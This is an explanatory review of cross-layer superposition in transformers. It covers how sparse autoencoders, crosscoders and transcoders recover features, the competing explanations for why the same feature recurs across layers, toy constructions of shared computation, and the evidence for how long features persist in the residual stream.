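# Cross-layer superposition and duplicated features across transformer layers

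## What does it mean to find the same feature in many layers?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Much of the field studies transformers, the networks behind current language models, which process text in a stack of layers. Researchers usually study one layer at a time. They record a layer's activity on a large body of text and break that activity into features that a person can name, such as mentions of California or expressions of sadness. When they move on to the next layer, they tend to find much the same features again.

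The same feature may appear in many layers for several reasons. One layer may write it to the residual stream once, where every later layer can read it. Later layers may add to it. Or several layers may compute it jointly, each contributing a part, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. The recorded activations look much alike in all three cases, although the network computes the feature differently in each.

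### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The MLP then adds a combination of the neurons' outputs back to the stream.

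The attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the residual stream without overwriting it. Layer 20 reads the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever layers 1 to 19 added, so a vector that layer 3 wrote is still in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses. Most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space, a view called the linear representation hypothesis. For example, when the text is in French, the network adds a particular vector to the residual stream, and it adds more of that vector the more strongly the property holds. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in its July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that it matters more to the hypothesis that features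 add together and scale with intensity than that each one occupies exactly one dimension.

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit more features into a layer than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. These features interfere with one another, so reading one also picks up a little of the others.

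The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features that are each either 0 or 1. If only f₁ is on, h is 1, and if only f₂ is on, h is −1, so ReLU applied to h recovers f₁ and ReLU applied to −h recovers f₂. This fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature is on for 1% of tokens, independently of the other, both are on for about one token in 10,000, and the ReLU reading accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear reading accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are.

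The same trick fits three features into a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If all three are on equally, their vectors sum to zero and all three readings are zero. Superposition therefore works to the extent that features are sparse, meaning rarely on at the same time. It shows up as polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are weak evidence of superposition on their own, since rotating perpendicular feature directions would make the neurons look just as mixed.

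### Training a dictionary at one layer

If a layer holds thousands of overlapping directions but uses only a few at a time, it should be possible to recover them from the layer's recorded activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this method back through decades of work on sparse coding. Its most common current form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which uses a dictionary of units to reconstruct one layer's activations, with only a few units active at a time.

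Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They ran text through the model and took the residual-stream vector x at that layer for each token. An encoder then computes one activation for each unit i of the dictionary, with learned weights wᵢ and a learned offset bᵢ:

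fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A decoder tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of learned vectors dᵢ, one for each unit, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small, on average over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared error penalizes bad reconstruction. The sum with the coefficient λ penalizes activity, which pushes the dictionary towards representations of x that use few units. It includes the decoder norm ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

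The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token (researchers call this average L0), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the units never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

That loss does not depend on what the network later does with x, so a unit of a trained dictionary may or may not match a feature of the network. These units are called latents to distinguish them from features. Shi and colleagues follow this usage because the method has to show that the two match. They also describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but found close matches for only 3 of the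 directions, so the failure could not be seen from a good reconstruction score. A different design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, which shows that the failure is not inevitable.

Anthropic's papers call latents "features". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) defend this usage in *Circuit Tracing*, arguing that the word better captures the units' computational role. That is reasonable in a paper about one method, but unhelpful when the question is whether the method's units are also the network's units.

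The other dictionaries differ in what their latents read and what they reconstruct. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the input of one layer's MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so its latents stand in for the MLP's neurons. A crosscoder reads from and writes to several layers. Each of its latents has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer it covers. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Crosscoders and CLTs can both be called cross-layer dictionaries.

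Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by running the original network with its MLP outputs swapped for the reconstructions of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For an 18-layer model, the replacement model using their largest CLT matched the original's top next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with under 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they also add back the CLT's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the outputs match the original's exactly.

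Ameisen and colleagues use this corrected version to build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active latent influences the others and the output on one prompt. They point out that the replacement can produce the same output as the original model through different steps. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement's responses to perturbations match the original model's.

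### The same text, layer after layer

If you train a separate SAE on the residual stream after every layer of a model, you can compare latents across layers. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, so anyone can make this comparison. If a latent at layer 10 fires on expressions of sadness, a latent at layer 11 may well fire on nearly the same tokens, and so may another at layer 12.

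The best early evidence that such repeats are widespread comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they label preliminary. They compared one crosscoder, covering all the layers of an 18-layer model, with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss. They concluded that the layers contain a good deal of redundant structure, which separate SAEs have to learn repeatedly.

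Whether a feature is "the same" across layers depends on the criterion. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues fitted a single dictionary to all layers, so a feature was the same if it pointed in the same direction everywhere. In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drift a good deal, even over layers where the latent stays strong, so the two criteria can disagree about the same latent. The crosscoder criterion is looser about direction, and it doesn't show which layer computed the feature.

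Duplicated features make it harder to read a circuit, the chain of features by which a network gets from input to output. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onwards, the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, and all three are still present at layer L+4. SAEs trained separately on each layer would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 latents. Most of the arrows between these latents would show only a feature at one layer causing itself at the next. The ideal picture has three features and a couple of arrows. Such repetition is a serious obstacle in real attribution graphs, which can have millions of edges before pruning. Merging the copies also carries a risk, because, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, the simplified causal story probably differs from the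 network's.

Duplication across layers also makes features hard to count. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had roughly 12 million latents that ever fired, but it covered only one layer. If dictionaries trained at each layer of an 18-layer model had one million live latents apiece, the model might have 18 million features, one million that persist through every layer, or any number in between. Adding up the layers can also undercount features. If neurons in three layers compute a feature together, a dictionary trained on one layer's MLP has access to only a fragment of it and may miss it altogether.

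Rare features add to the uncertainty. Olah noted in Anthropic's July issue that a dictionary with 13 million latents had units for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew small coffee shops there. He took this to suggest that there were at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had resolved. Shi and colleagues also found no published theoretical bound on how many features a network can hold when it spreads them over several layers.

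### What could produce the copies

The simplest explanation is that the feature persists. One layer writes it to the residual stream, and it stays readable for many layers because nothing cancels it. A dictionary trained at any of those layers finds the same direction, so training dictionaries at many layers produces many copies of a feature the network computed only once.

Amplification starts the same way, but later layers read the feature and add more of it. Suppose the direction for French text has strength 1 after layer 5 and strength 2 after layer 6. Under amplification, the neurons in layer 6 responded to what layer 5 wrote, and they would have had nothing to strengthen if layer 5 had written nothing.

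Cross-layer superposition would also produce these two numbers. Layers 5 and 6 both read the evidence for French from earlier layers, and each contributes half of the final strength. Layer 6 would add its 1 even if layer 5 added nothing. Neurons in the two layers compute the feature together, as if they were in the same layer. We cannot distinguish this from amplification by measuring only the feature's strength at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that many of their crosscoder latents built up gradually over several layers, which fits cross-layer superposition, but they acknowledged that a feature produced at one layer and amplified at the next would look the same.

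In a multi-step circuit, one layer produces an intermediate feature and a later layer turns it into a different one. These features are distinct, but they can look like copies of one feature if they fire on overlapping text. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, gives an example. The prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the model has to get to Sacramento. Turning latents off one by one showed that the latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers mattered most for choosing Sacramento over Albany. Text about the Lakers is very often also about Los Angeles, so someone who matched latents only by the text they fire on could easily treat those two as the same feature.

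These latents still represent different steps. When the researchers asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, while those for California and Los Angeles hardly did. All five latents come from one dictionary at the middle layer, so the example does not show which layer produced which latent, and the researchers describe it as somewhat cherry-picked.

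Lindsey and colleagues found latents that look more like duplicates when they compared the residual stream before an MLP with that MLP's output. One newly computed latent fired on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for specific words of this kind in particular contexts. On the word "special", a narrow latent and the broad one would both be active, one layer apart, and merging them would hide the step from the word to the category. Lindsey and colleagues present this as an anecdote, and how common such pairs are is an open question.

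The last possibility is that the dictionary method creates the copies. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the network uses what it reconstructs. Suppose the activations at one layer form a curve, a dictionary splits the curve into a dozen latents, and the next layer only rotates the space. A dictionary trained on the next layer would find the same dozen pieces, but this match would not be evidence that the network treats any piece as a unit.

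Similar duplication happens within a single layer. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while a dictionary also trained to preserve the network's behaviour used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. Cross-layer dictionaries risk the opposite error, since a method that rewards merging may merge features that the network keeps separate.

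These explanations can all be true of one model, or of one feature at different depths. For example, a feature might arise jointly in layers 5 and 6, persist to layer 12, and be amplified at layer 13.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "cross-layer superposition" goes back at least to a short note by Brian Chen and Olah in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They had trained one-layer transformers under pressure to keep few neurons active, hoping each neuron would have a single meaning. One neuron instead responded to three unrelated kinds of input, including "it" followed by "'s" and "some" followed by "of". No other neuron fired to show which kind was present, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because its output also depends on the rest of the residual stream, which held the missing information. Chen and Olah described the neuron as in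 superposition with the residual stream and suggested that this was one case of a more general issue, cross-layer superposition.

The case is rather different from the later meaning of the term, because the model had only one MLP layer and so could not share computation across layers of neurons. The same issue included a request for outside researchers to build a toy language model that exhibits cross-layer superposition.

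In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave cross-layer superposition as one of their reasons for training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of on MLP activations. In theory, the residual stream at a given layer already contains the sum of what several earlier layers contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the term "cross-layer superposition" its present meaning in their October 2024 crosscoder note. They observed that, because every layer adds to one linear stream, two successive layers are "almost parallel branches", except that the earlier can also influence the later. If a network has more layers than a computation has steps, it may be natural for the network to split one step between two layers. Their argument at that point was a thought experiment with a one-step circuit, and they did not identify a feature that several layers of a trained model demonstrably computed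 together.

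## How could several layers compute one feature together?

Lindsey and colleagues' picture of two layers as "almost parallel branches" follows from a short calculation. Take two successive MLP layers and leave attention aside for now. Let r₀ be the residual stream before them, and let f₁ and f₂ be the functions that the two MLPs compute. The first layer adds f₁(r₀) to the stream. The second layer reads the result and adds its own output:

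r₂ = r₀ + f₁(r₀) + f₂(r₀ + f₁(r₀))

The two layers form a sequence only because f₁(r₀) appears inside f₂. If f₂ gives the same output whether or not f₁(r₀) is part of its input, the equation becomes

r₂ = r₀ + f₁(r₀) + f₂(r₀)

If two MLP layers both read the same residual stream vector r₀, their order doesn't matter. Each MLP has the form fᵢ(r) = Vᵢ ReLU(Wᵢr + bᵢ), where the rows of Wᵢ are the neurons' input weights and the columns of Vᵢ are the vectors they write. Placing W₁ above W₂ and V₁ beside V₂ gives the weights of one MLP that computes f₁ + f₂, so two layers of 100 neurons act as one layer of 200. Two consecutive layers are exactly equivalent to this wider layer if W₂V₁ = 0, which means that the input weights of every neuron in layer 2 are orthogonal to every vector that layer 1 writes.

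Consider a small network whose stream has two coordinates and starts at (x, 0). Layer 1 has one neuron, which computes ReLU(x), and layer 2 has one neuron, which computes ReLU(−x). Both write to the second coordinate. Layer 1 adds x when x is positive, and layer 2 adds −x when x is negative, so the second coordinate ends up as |x|. No single ReLU neuron can compute |x|, because its output is flat on one side. One layer with two neurons could do it, since neither neuron needs the other's output, but a network with one neuron per layer needs two layers.

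In a stack of ten layers, no layer's output could depend on what any earlier layer wrote, a condition that covers 45 pairs of layers. Real networks are unlikely to meet it exactly, but they may come close. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so if layer 1 shifts the input of a layer 2 neuron by 0.05, the neuron's activation shifts by at most 0.05. These shifts may be small, because two random directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. In a real transformer, attention also acts between the MLPs, and each MLP reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so a large write by one layer can slightly shrink everything the next one reads.

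Lindsey and colleagues thought such splitting might be natural when a model has more layers than a circuit has steps. Suppose an 18-layer model contains a three-step circuit. If each step occupies one layer, the neurons in the other 15 layers contribute nothing. If each step is spread over six layers, it can use six times as many neurons. The argument depends on circuits being short compared with the model, and the note includes no measurements of their length.

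### Scattering a network of ANDs over ten layers

Extra neurons matter more for computing features than for storing them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish the residual stream, where superposition compresses features the model has already computed, from the neurons, which must extract those features. If there are more features to compute than neurons, each neuron must on average help compute several.

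*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task for studying this, called the universal AND. The inputs are m properties, each on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at a time. The network must make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of neuron activations. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the AND of one pair, since it outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so using one neuron per pair takes 4,950 neurons.

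One construction shares neurons among pairs of inputs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of inputs a and b, you average all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

For example, take 1,000 neurons and put each input into each neuron's subset with probability 1/10. A neuron then reads about ten inputs, and about ten neurons read both a and b. Suppose exactly three inputs are on:

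- If a, b and c are on, each of the ten neurons outputs 1, or 2 if it also reads c. The average is about 1.1.
- If a, c and d are on, a neuron outputs something only if it also reads c or d. The average is about 0.2.
- If neither a nor b is on, a neuron fires only if it reads two of the other three. The average is about 0.03.

Because the subsets are chosen at random, these averages vary by about 0.1, but a cut-off near 0.6 separates the first case from the others for most pairs. About 1% of pairs share three neurons or fewer, which makes their readings less reliable. This network has about a fifth of the 4,950 neurons, so every reading has some error.

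Suppose the 1,000 neurons are assigned at random to ten MLP layers, about 100 to a layer. The residual stream has 100 dimensions reserved for the inputs and another 1,000 for the outputs, one for each neuron. Every neuron reads only from the input dimensions and writes only to its own output dimension, so it receives the same input in layer 10 as it would in layer 1. The ten layers compute the same ANDs as one layer of 1,000 neurons, but no single layer computes any AND on its own.

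The MLP output of layer 4 gives a dictionary trained on it little evidence about whether a given pair of inputs, a and b, is on. On average the layer contains one of the ten neurons for a pair, and for about 37% of pairs it contains none. A neuron for a and b also reads about ten other inputs, so it fires for any of about 66 pairs. If the three active inputs are chosen at random, the neuron fires on about 3.7% of examples, and a and b are both on in only about one in 61 of those. The layer's other neurons add little evidence, because usually only two or three neurons in the layer are active at once. If all ten neurons for the pair fire, a and b are almost certainly on, but these neurons are in different layers.

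A dictionary trained on the residual stream works better at later layers, because the stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. After layer 5, the stream holds about half of the ten neurons' outputs, so the sum for an active AND is about half its final value and noisier relative to its size than it will be at the end. After layer 9, most of the sum is present. The strength of each AND therefore grows gradually through the layers, as did the strength of many of the crosscoder latents that Lindsey and colleagues studied.

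The formal result is less practical than this example may suggest. For a fixed number of active inputs, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. Shi and colleagues estimate that number to be on the order of (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading, and they note that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that comes to 2.5 trillion neurons, about five times as many as one neuron per pair would take. The theorem shows that sharing neurons takes fewer of them when m is large enough, but not that it does so at the width of a real layer.

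Real networks also don't have a separate dimension for every feature. Hänni and colleagues extend the construction to inputs that are themselves in superposition. Each neuron then reads its inputs along nearly perpendicular directions, and the required width grows roughly as the square root of m. If the outputs shared those dimensions too, later layers would pick up some of what earlier layers wrote, so the ten layers would be only approximately parallel.

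### What each layer reads and writes

The four explanations for repeated features differ in what the later layers read. Let u be the direction of the feature, and let e be the evidence for it, meaning whatever earlier features the network computes it from. Compare an earlier layer with a later one:

| Explanation | Earlier layer | Later layer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | reads e, writes u | writes nothing along u | Layer 3 writes u at strength 1, and the strength is still 1 at layer 12. |
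| Amplification | reads e, writes u | reads u, writes more of u | Layer 3 writes 1. Layer 4 adds half of whatever it finds along u, which brings the strength to 1.5. |
| Cross-layer superposition | reads e, writes part of u | reads e, writes another part of u | Layer 3 writes ReLU(x) and layer 4 writes ReLU(−x), both along u, which gives \|x\|. |
| Multi-step circuit | reads e, writes a different feature v | reads v, writes u | Layer 3 writes v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Layer 4 writes u = ReLU(v + x₃ − 1), the AND of three inputs. |

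Let w be the amount the later layer writes along u, and let w₀ be the amount it would write if the earlier layer's output were missing from its input. Under persistence, w is zero. Under cross-layer superposition, w is nonzero on at least some inputs, and w₀ equals w. Under amplification, w₀ is zero.

A multi-step circuit also has w₀ = 0. In the example, the later neuron outputs 1 when all three inputs are on and 0 if v is missing. Unlike in amplification, v and u are different features, but u is on only when v is, so if x₃ is usually on as well, the two will fire on nearly the same text. Researchers can estimate w₀ by removing the earlier layer's contribution and running the later layer again, although that is harder in a real model than it sounds.

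Layers that compute a feature jointly can each contribute a different part of it, rather than a weaker copy of the whole. In the |x| example, a dictionary trained on layer 3's MLP output would find a latent for "x is positive", and one trained on layer 4's would find a latent for "x is negative".

Some researchers use "cross-layer superposition" more loosely. Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, use it for a few sparse features that are active at the same time in several layers and together encode one concept. This definition would include amplified features, since it doesn't specify what the later layers read. It would exclude the |x| network, where only one layer contributes on any given input.

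### Mixed cases

Most trained networks probably fall between these pure types. Suppose a neuron in layer 4 reads the evidence e with weight 1 and reads u with weight 0.2. If e is 1 and layer 3 has already written u at strength 1, the neuron adds 1.2 to u. Without layer 3, it would have added 1. So one sixth of its contribution depends on layer 3, and the rest is parallel computation. If the weight on u were 0.5, that share would be one third. If the weight on e were also zero, the neuron would be a pure amplifier. Any line between cross-layer superposition and amplification would therefore be arbitrary.

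A nonlinear neuron can make each layer's share of a feature hard to define. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(e + u − 1), where e is the evidence and u is layer 3's contribution. When both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either one brings the output to zero, so these removals don't show how to divide the credit between them. Layer 3's share may also change from one token to the next. When e is 2, the same neuron would output 1 without layer 3's contribution.

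The dependence can also run the other way, with a later layer adding less when earlier layers have written more. A neuron that computes ReLU(e − u) adds whatever is missing. If e is 2 and layer 3 has written 1, the neuron adds 1. If layer 3 has written nothing, it adds 2, so the total is 2 either way. Here w₀ is larger than w. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq et al., 2025) cites earlier findings of such self-repair, where a network still produces its output after a researcher removes a part that normally matters. A layer like this reads what earlier layers wrote, so it is not parallel to them, but it also computes the feature from the evidence.

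Steps can overlap too. Suppose a second step needs the ANDs from the ten-layer network above. If its neurons are all in layer 11, they read finished values. If some are in layer 6, those neurons read values that are about half formed and noisier. Layers 6 to 10 would then be completing the first step while carrying out the second. The network would still contain a sequence of two steps, but no boundary between layers would separate them.

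The classification also depends on whether you match features by direction or by the text they fire on. Lindsey and colleagues compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output and found many latents with substantial weight in both, often along rather different directions. They suggest that MLP layers pass many features on along a different axis without changing them nonlinearly. A layer that reads u and writes the same information along a new direction u′ is amplifying the feature if you match by text, but producing a new one if you match by direction.

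### Would training produce joint computation?

A construction only shows that suitable weights exist. Shi and colleagues note that the published constructions do not guarantee that training will find them.

There are reasons to think a network could easily spread one feature across several layers. The training loss depends on the network's output, so it does not directly reward keeping a computation inside one layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, does not reward it either. You can replace a neuron with two copies in different layers, dividing all their weights and offsets by √2, and the sum of squares stays the same. As long as the later copy does not read what the earlier one wrote, each copy contributes half of the original output, and the network's output is unchanged.

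Neurons are also a tighter limit than dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. Storing n features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log n, but computing n ANDs at a fixed depth takes a layer width of at least about √(n log n). Ignoring constants, a million features would take about 20 dimensions to store and more than 4,000 neurons to compute. The bound comes from counting the parameters needed to specify the task, and ten layers hold ten times as many parameters as one. A network that computes many features could therefore benefit from using neurons in several layers.

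Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable by some weighted sum of its neurons. The same should hold for several random layers that read the same inputs, so gradient descent might strengthen an AND already present in each layer instead of building it from nothing. The result also means that a researcher may be able to read an AND from a layer even if the network never uses it.

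In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a single layer on the universal AND, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. He weighted the loss so that the rare cases where both inputs of a pair are on counted as much in total as the common cases where neither is. Unlike in the sparse construction, every neuron in the trained layer read every input. The weights were roughly 0.1 or −0.25, and about three quarters of them were positive.

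For any pair of inputs, the signs of these two weights divide the neurons into four groups. Suppose the neurons have a constant offset of 0.05 and the other inputs are ignored. Neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 if both inputs are on, 0.15 if one is on, and 0.05 if neither is. Neurons with two negative weights output 0.05 if neither input is on and 0 otherwise. Neurons with one weight of each sign output 0.15 if only their positive input is on, 0.05 if neither is, and 0 otherwise. Adding the averages of the first two groups, subtracting the averages of the two mixed groups, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, which averaging over many neurons reduces.

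With more neurons, this solution spreads every computation more widely. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, training did not assign one to each pair. If you scattered the 1,000 neurons over ten layers, each layer would have, for any pair of inputs, about 56 neurons with two positive weights, 19 of each mixed kind and 6 with two negative weights. Each layer would have its own estimate of every AND, with about ten times the variance of the full network's. Dictionaries trained on the ten layers could then find ten noisy copies of one feature, whereas in the sparse construction many layers had nothing to find. This is an extrapolation, because Newgas trained only one layer. Training also produced cruder solutions in place of his circuit when ten or more inputs were on at once.

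A few small trained networks spread computations across layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with two residual MLP layers of 25 neurons each to output approximately xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs xᵢ. It learned to compute individual functions with neurons in both layers. Bushnaq and colleagues did the same with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, and each function was again spread over all the layers. Their method splits a network's weights into components, and in both cases it recovered one component per function, but they say the results for these networks were sensitive to the random seed.

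These networks write the output for function i along the same direction that carries the input xᵢ. Anything layer 1 adds towards ReLU(xᵢ) therefore changes what layer 2 reads as xᵢ, so the layers don't compute strictly in parallel. Layer 2 might correct or build on layer 1's output, so the two-layer network could fall anywhere between joint computation and amplification.

Researchers also dispute whether this kind of training task produces shared computation at all. Shi and colleagues review two later studies of the one-layer version, which has 50 neurons for 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's random embedding had slightly mixed the inputs in the training target, and that the advantage over a simple solution disappeared without that mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on a target without the mixing. With the usual squared-error loss, the network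 computed half the functions and dropped the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each function over five to seven neurons. A two-layer network trained with squared-error loss might place 25 functions in each layer and share none between them.

The main drawback of joint computation is that it uses up depth. Layers that work in parallel cannot build on each other's results, so a task with many steps leaves less room for joint computation. Hänni and colleagues also need extra layers between steps to clean up accumulated error, so a deep circuit in their construction uses two network layers per step. A feature that many later features depend on has to be ready early, which favours finishing it in one or two layers. Joint computation seems most likely for features that take few steps, gain from extra neurons and are not needed until late in the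 network.

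## How long does a feature stay in the residual stream?

Trained models contain features that last for several layers, but there is much less evidence of features that last through a whole network. The share that survives even one layer depends on the criterion for treating two features as the same. If every repeated feature were a single feature persisting across layers, researchers could merge the copies without losing any information about the computation.

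### One dictionary for all layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, looked for features that persist across the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. They reasoned that because each layer adds to the stream, the vector at any layer should be a sum of contributions from all the layers below it. They therefore fitted one dictionary to the vectors from every layer. Like an SAE, this dictionary rebuilds each vector from a few learned directions, but it has no encoder, so they found the strengths of the directions by solving a small optimization problem for each vector.

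Yun and colleagues followed each direction through the network by averaging its 1,000 largest strengths at each layer. The averages changed smoothly with depth. Some directions peaked in the early layers and faded slowly, while others grew strong only in the late layers. They concluded that the network carries a strong early feature to the last layer, with gradually less weight as other features join it.

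One of their directions responds to the word "left". At layer 0 its strongest examples mix several senses, such as a left hand, a party's left wing and a man who left his family. By layer 2 most of them use the verb, and by layer 4 all of them do. A classifier that used only this direction's strength at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5% and 96.3%).

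The smooth curves are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because the 1,000 strongest examples at layer 3 may not be the same words as the 1,000 strongest at layer 4. A direction could be active on different words at each layer and still have a smooth curve. The direction for "left" also persists across layers but comes to represent a different property.

Measuring how long a feature persists requires following individual tokens across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson et al.) did this by training one SAE on the residual stream after every layer, treating a token's vectors at 12 layers as 12 separate training examples. All layers share the same encoder and decoder, so each latent stands for the same direction at every layer, as in the BERT dictionary. The SAE keeps the 32 strongest latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero. Most of the models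 came from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, and had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

For each latent, they measured how its activation was distributed over the layers. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on two tokens, only at layer 3 on one and only at layer 9 on the other. Its activation has no spread across layers on either token alone, but over both tokens its average layer is 6 and the variance is 9. Over ten million tokens, the average variance of a single latent was between 54% and 88% of the variance of all latents together, so most latents were active at widely different depths. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all its tokens.

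These percentages translate roughly into layers. If activity is spread evenly over a 12-layer model, the total variance is about 12. A single latent has about 70% of that, or 8.3, and 5% of 8.3 is about 0.42. A latent that is equally active at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25, and at three it has 0.67, so the average corresponds to a latent that stays on for two or three layers. But the average would also be 0.42 if one firing in twenty lasted ten layers and the rest lasted one. Such a mixture is plausible, because Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at only one layer on individual prompts.

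The spread over many tokens generally increased with model size. The vectors at neighbouring layers were also more similar in larger models, which suggests that each layer of a large model changes the stream relatively little.

Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. A latent may be active at more layers across many tokens than on a single token partly because information arrives at different depths. A network could detect that a text concerns Estonia at the first layer if the current token is the country's name, but it may need many layers to infer this from earlier tokens. That would explain why the starting layer varies, but not why the latent soon switches off again.

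When a feature drops out of the SAE's top 32 at a later layer, it may have changed direction, or a later layer may have erased it, but it may also still be there at full strength. The norm of the stream grows with depth, and the SAE receives a standardized copy of each vector, so a feature of constant length shrinks relative to everything around it and can drop out even though a later neuron could still read it. The result is therefore good evidence against directions that stay prominent for many layers, but weaker evidence against directions that stay readable.

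Lawson and colleagues tested whether some features persist across layers but go undetected because their directions change. They used the tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that converts its residual stream into the coordinates of the last layer, and trained new SAEs on the converted vectors. On single tokens, latents spread over somewhat more layers. Over many tokens, the variance of a latent fell to about 40% of the total, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This check is useful but incomplete, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output and may not undo a particular feature's change of direction.

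The SAEs also varied in quality. Replacing the stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by about 0.4 to 0.6 for the Pythia models but by about 1.5 for Gemma 2 2B, so the Gemma results deserve less weight.

### Matching the dictionary of one layer to the next

A separate dictionary for each layer allows a feature's direction to change. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared the SAEs at neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. Each SAE has 24,576 latents, so two neighbouring layers have about 600 million possible pairs. They calculated the correlation between the activations of each pair over ten million tokens, and counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95.

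A latent for the word "panic" persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. Most latents did not last as long. At each layer, more than half either appeared without a predecessor or disappeared without a successor, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by judgment. They looked at pairs of latents near a trial threshold, decided whether the descriptions GPT-3.5 had written for them meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold until it settled. They found that several of the descriptions were wrong. With a lower threshold, many of the features counted as disappearing would be counted as surviving.

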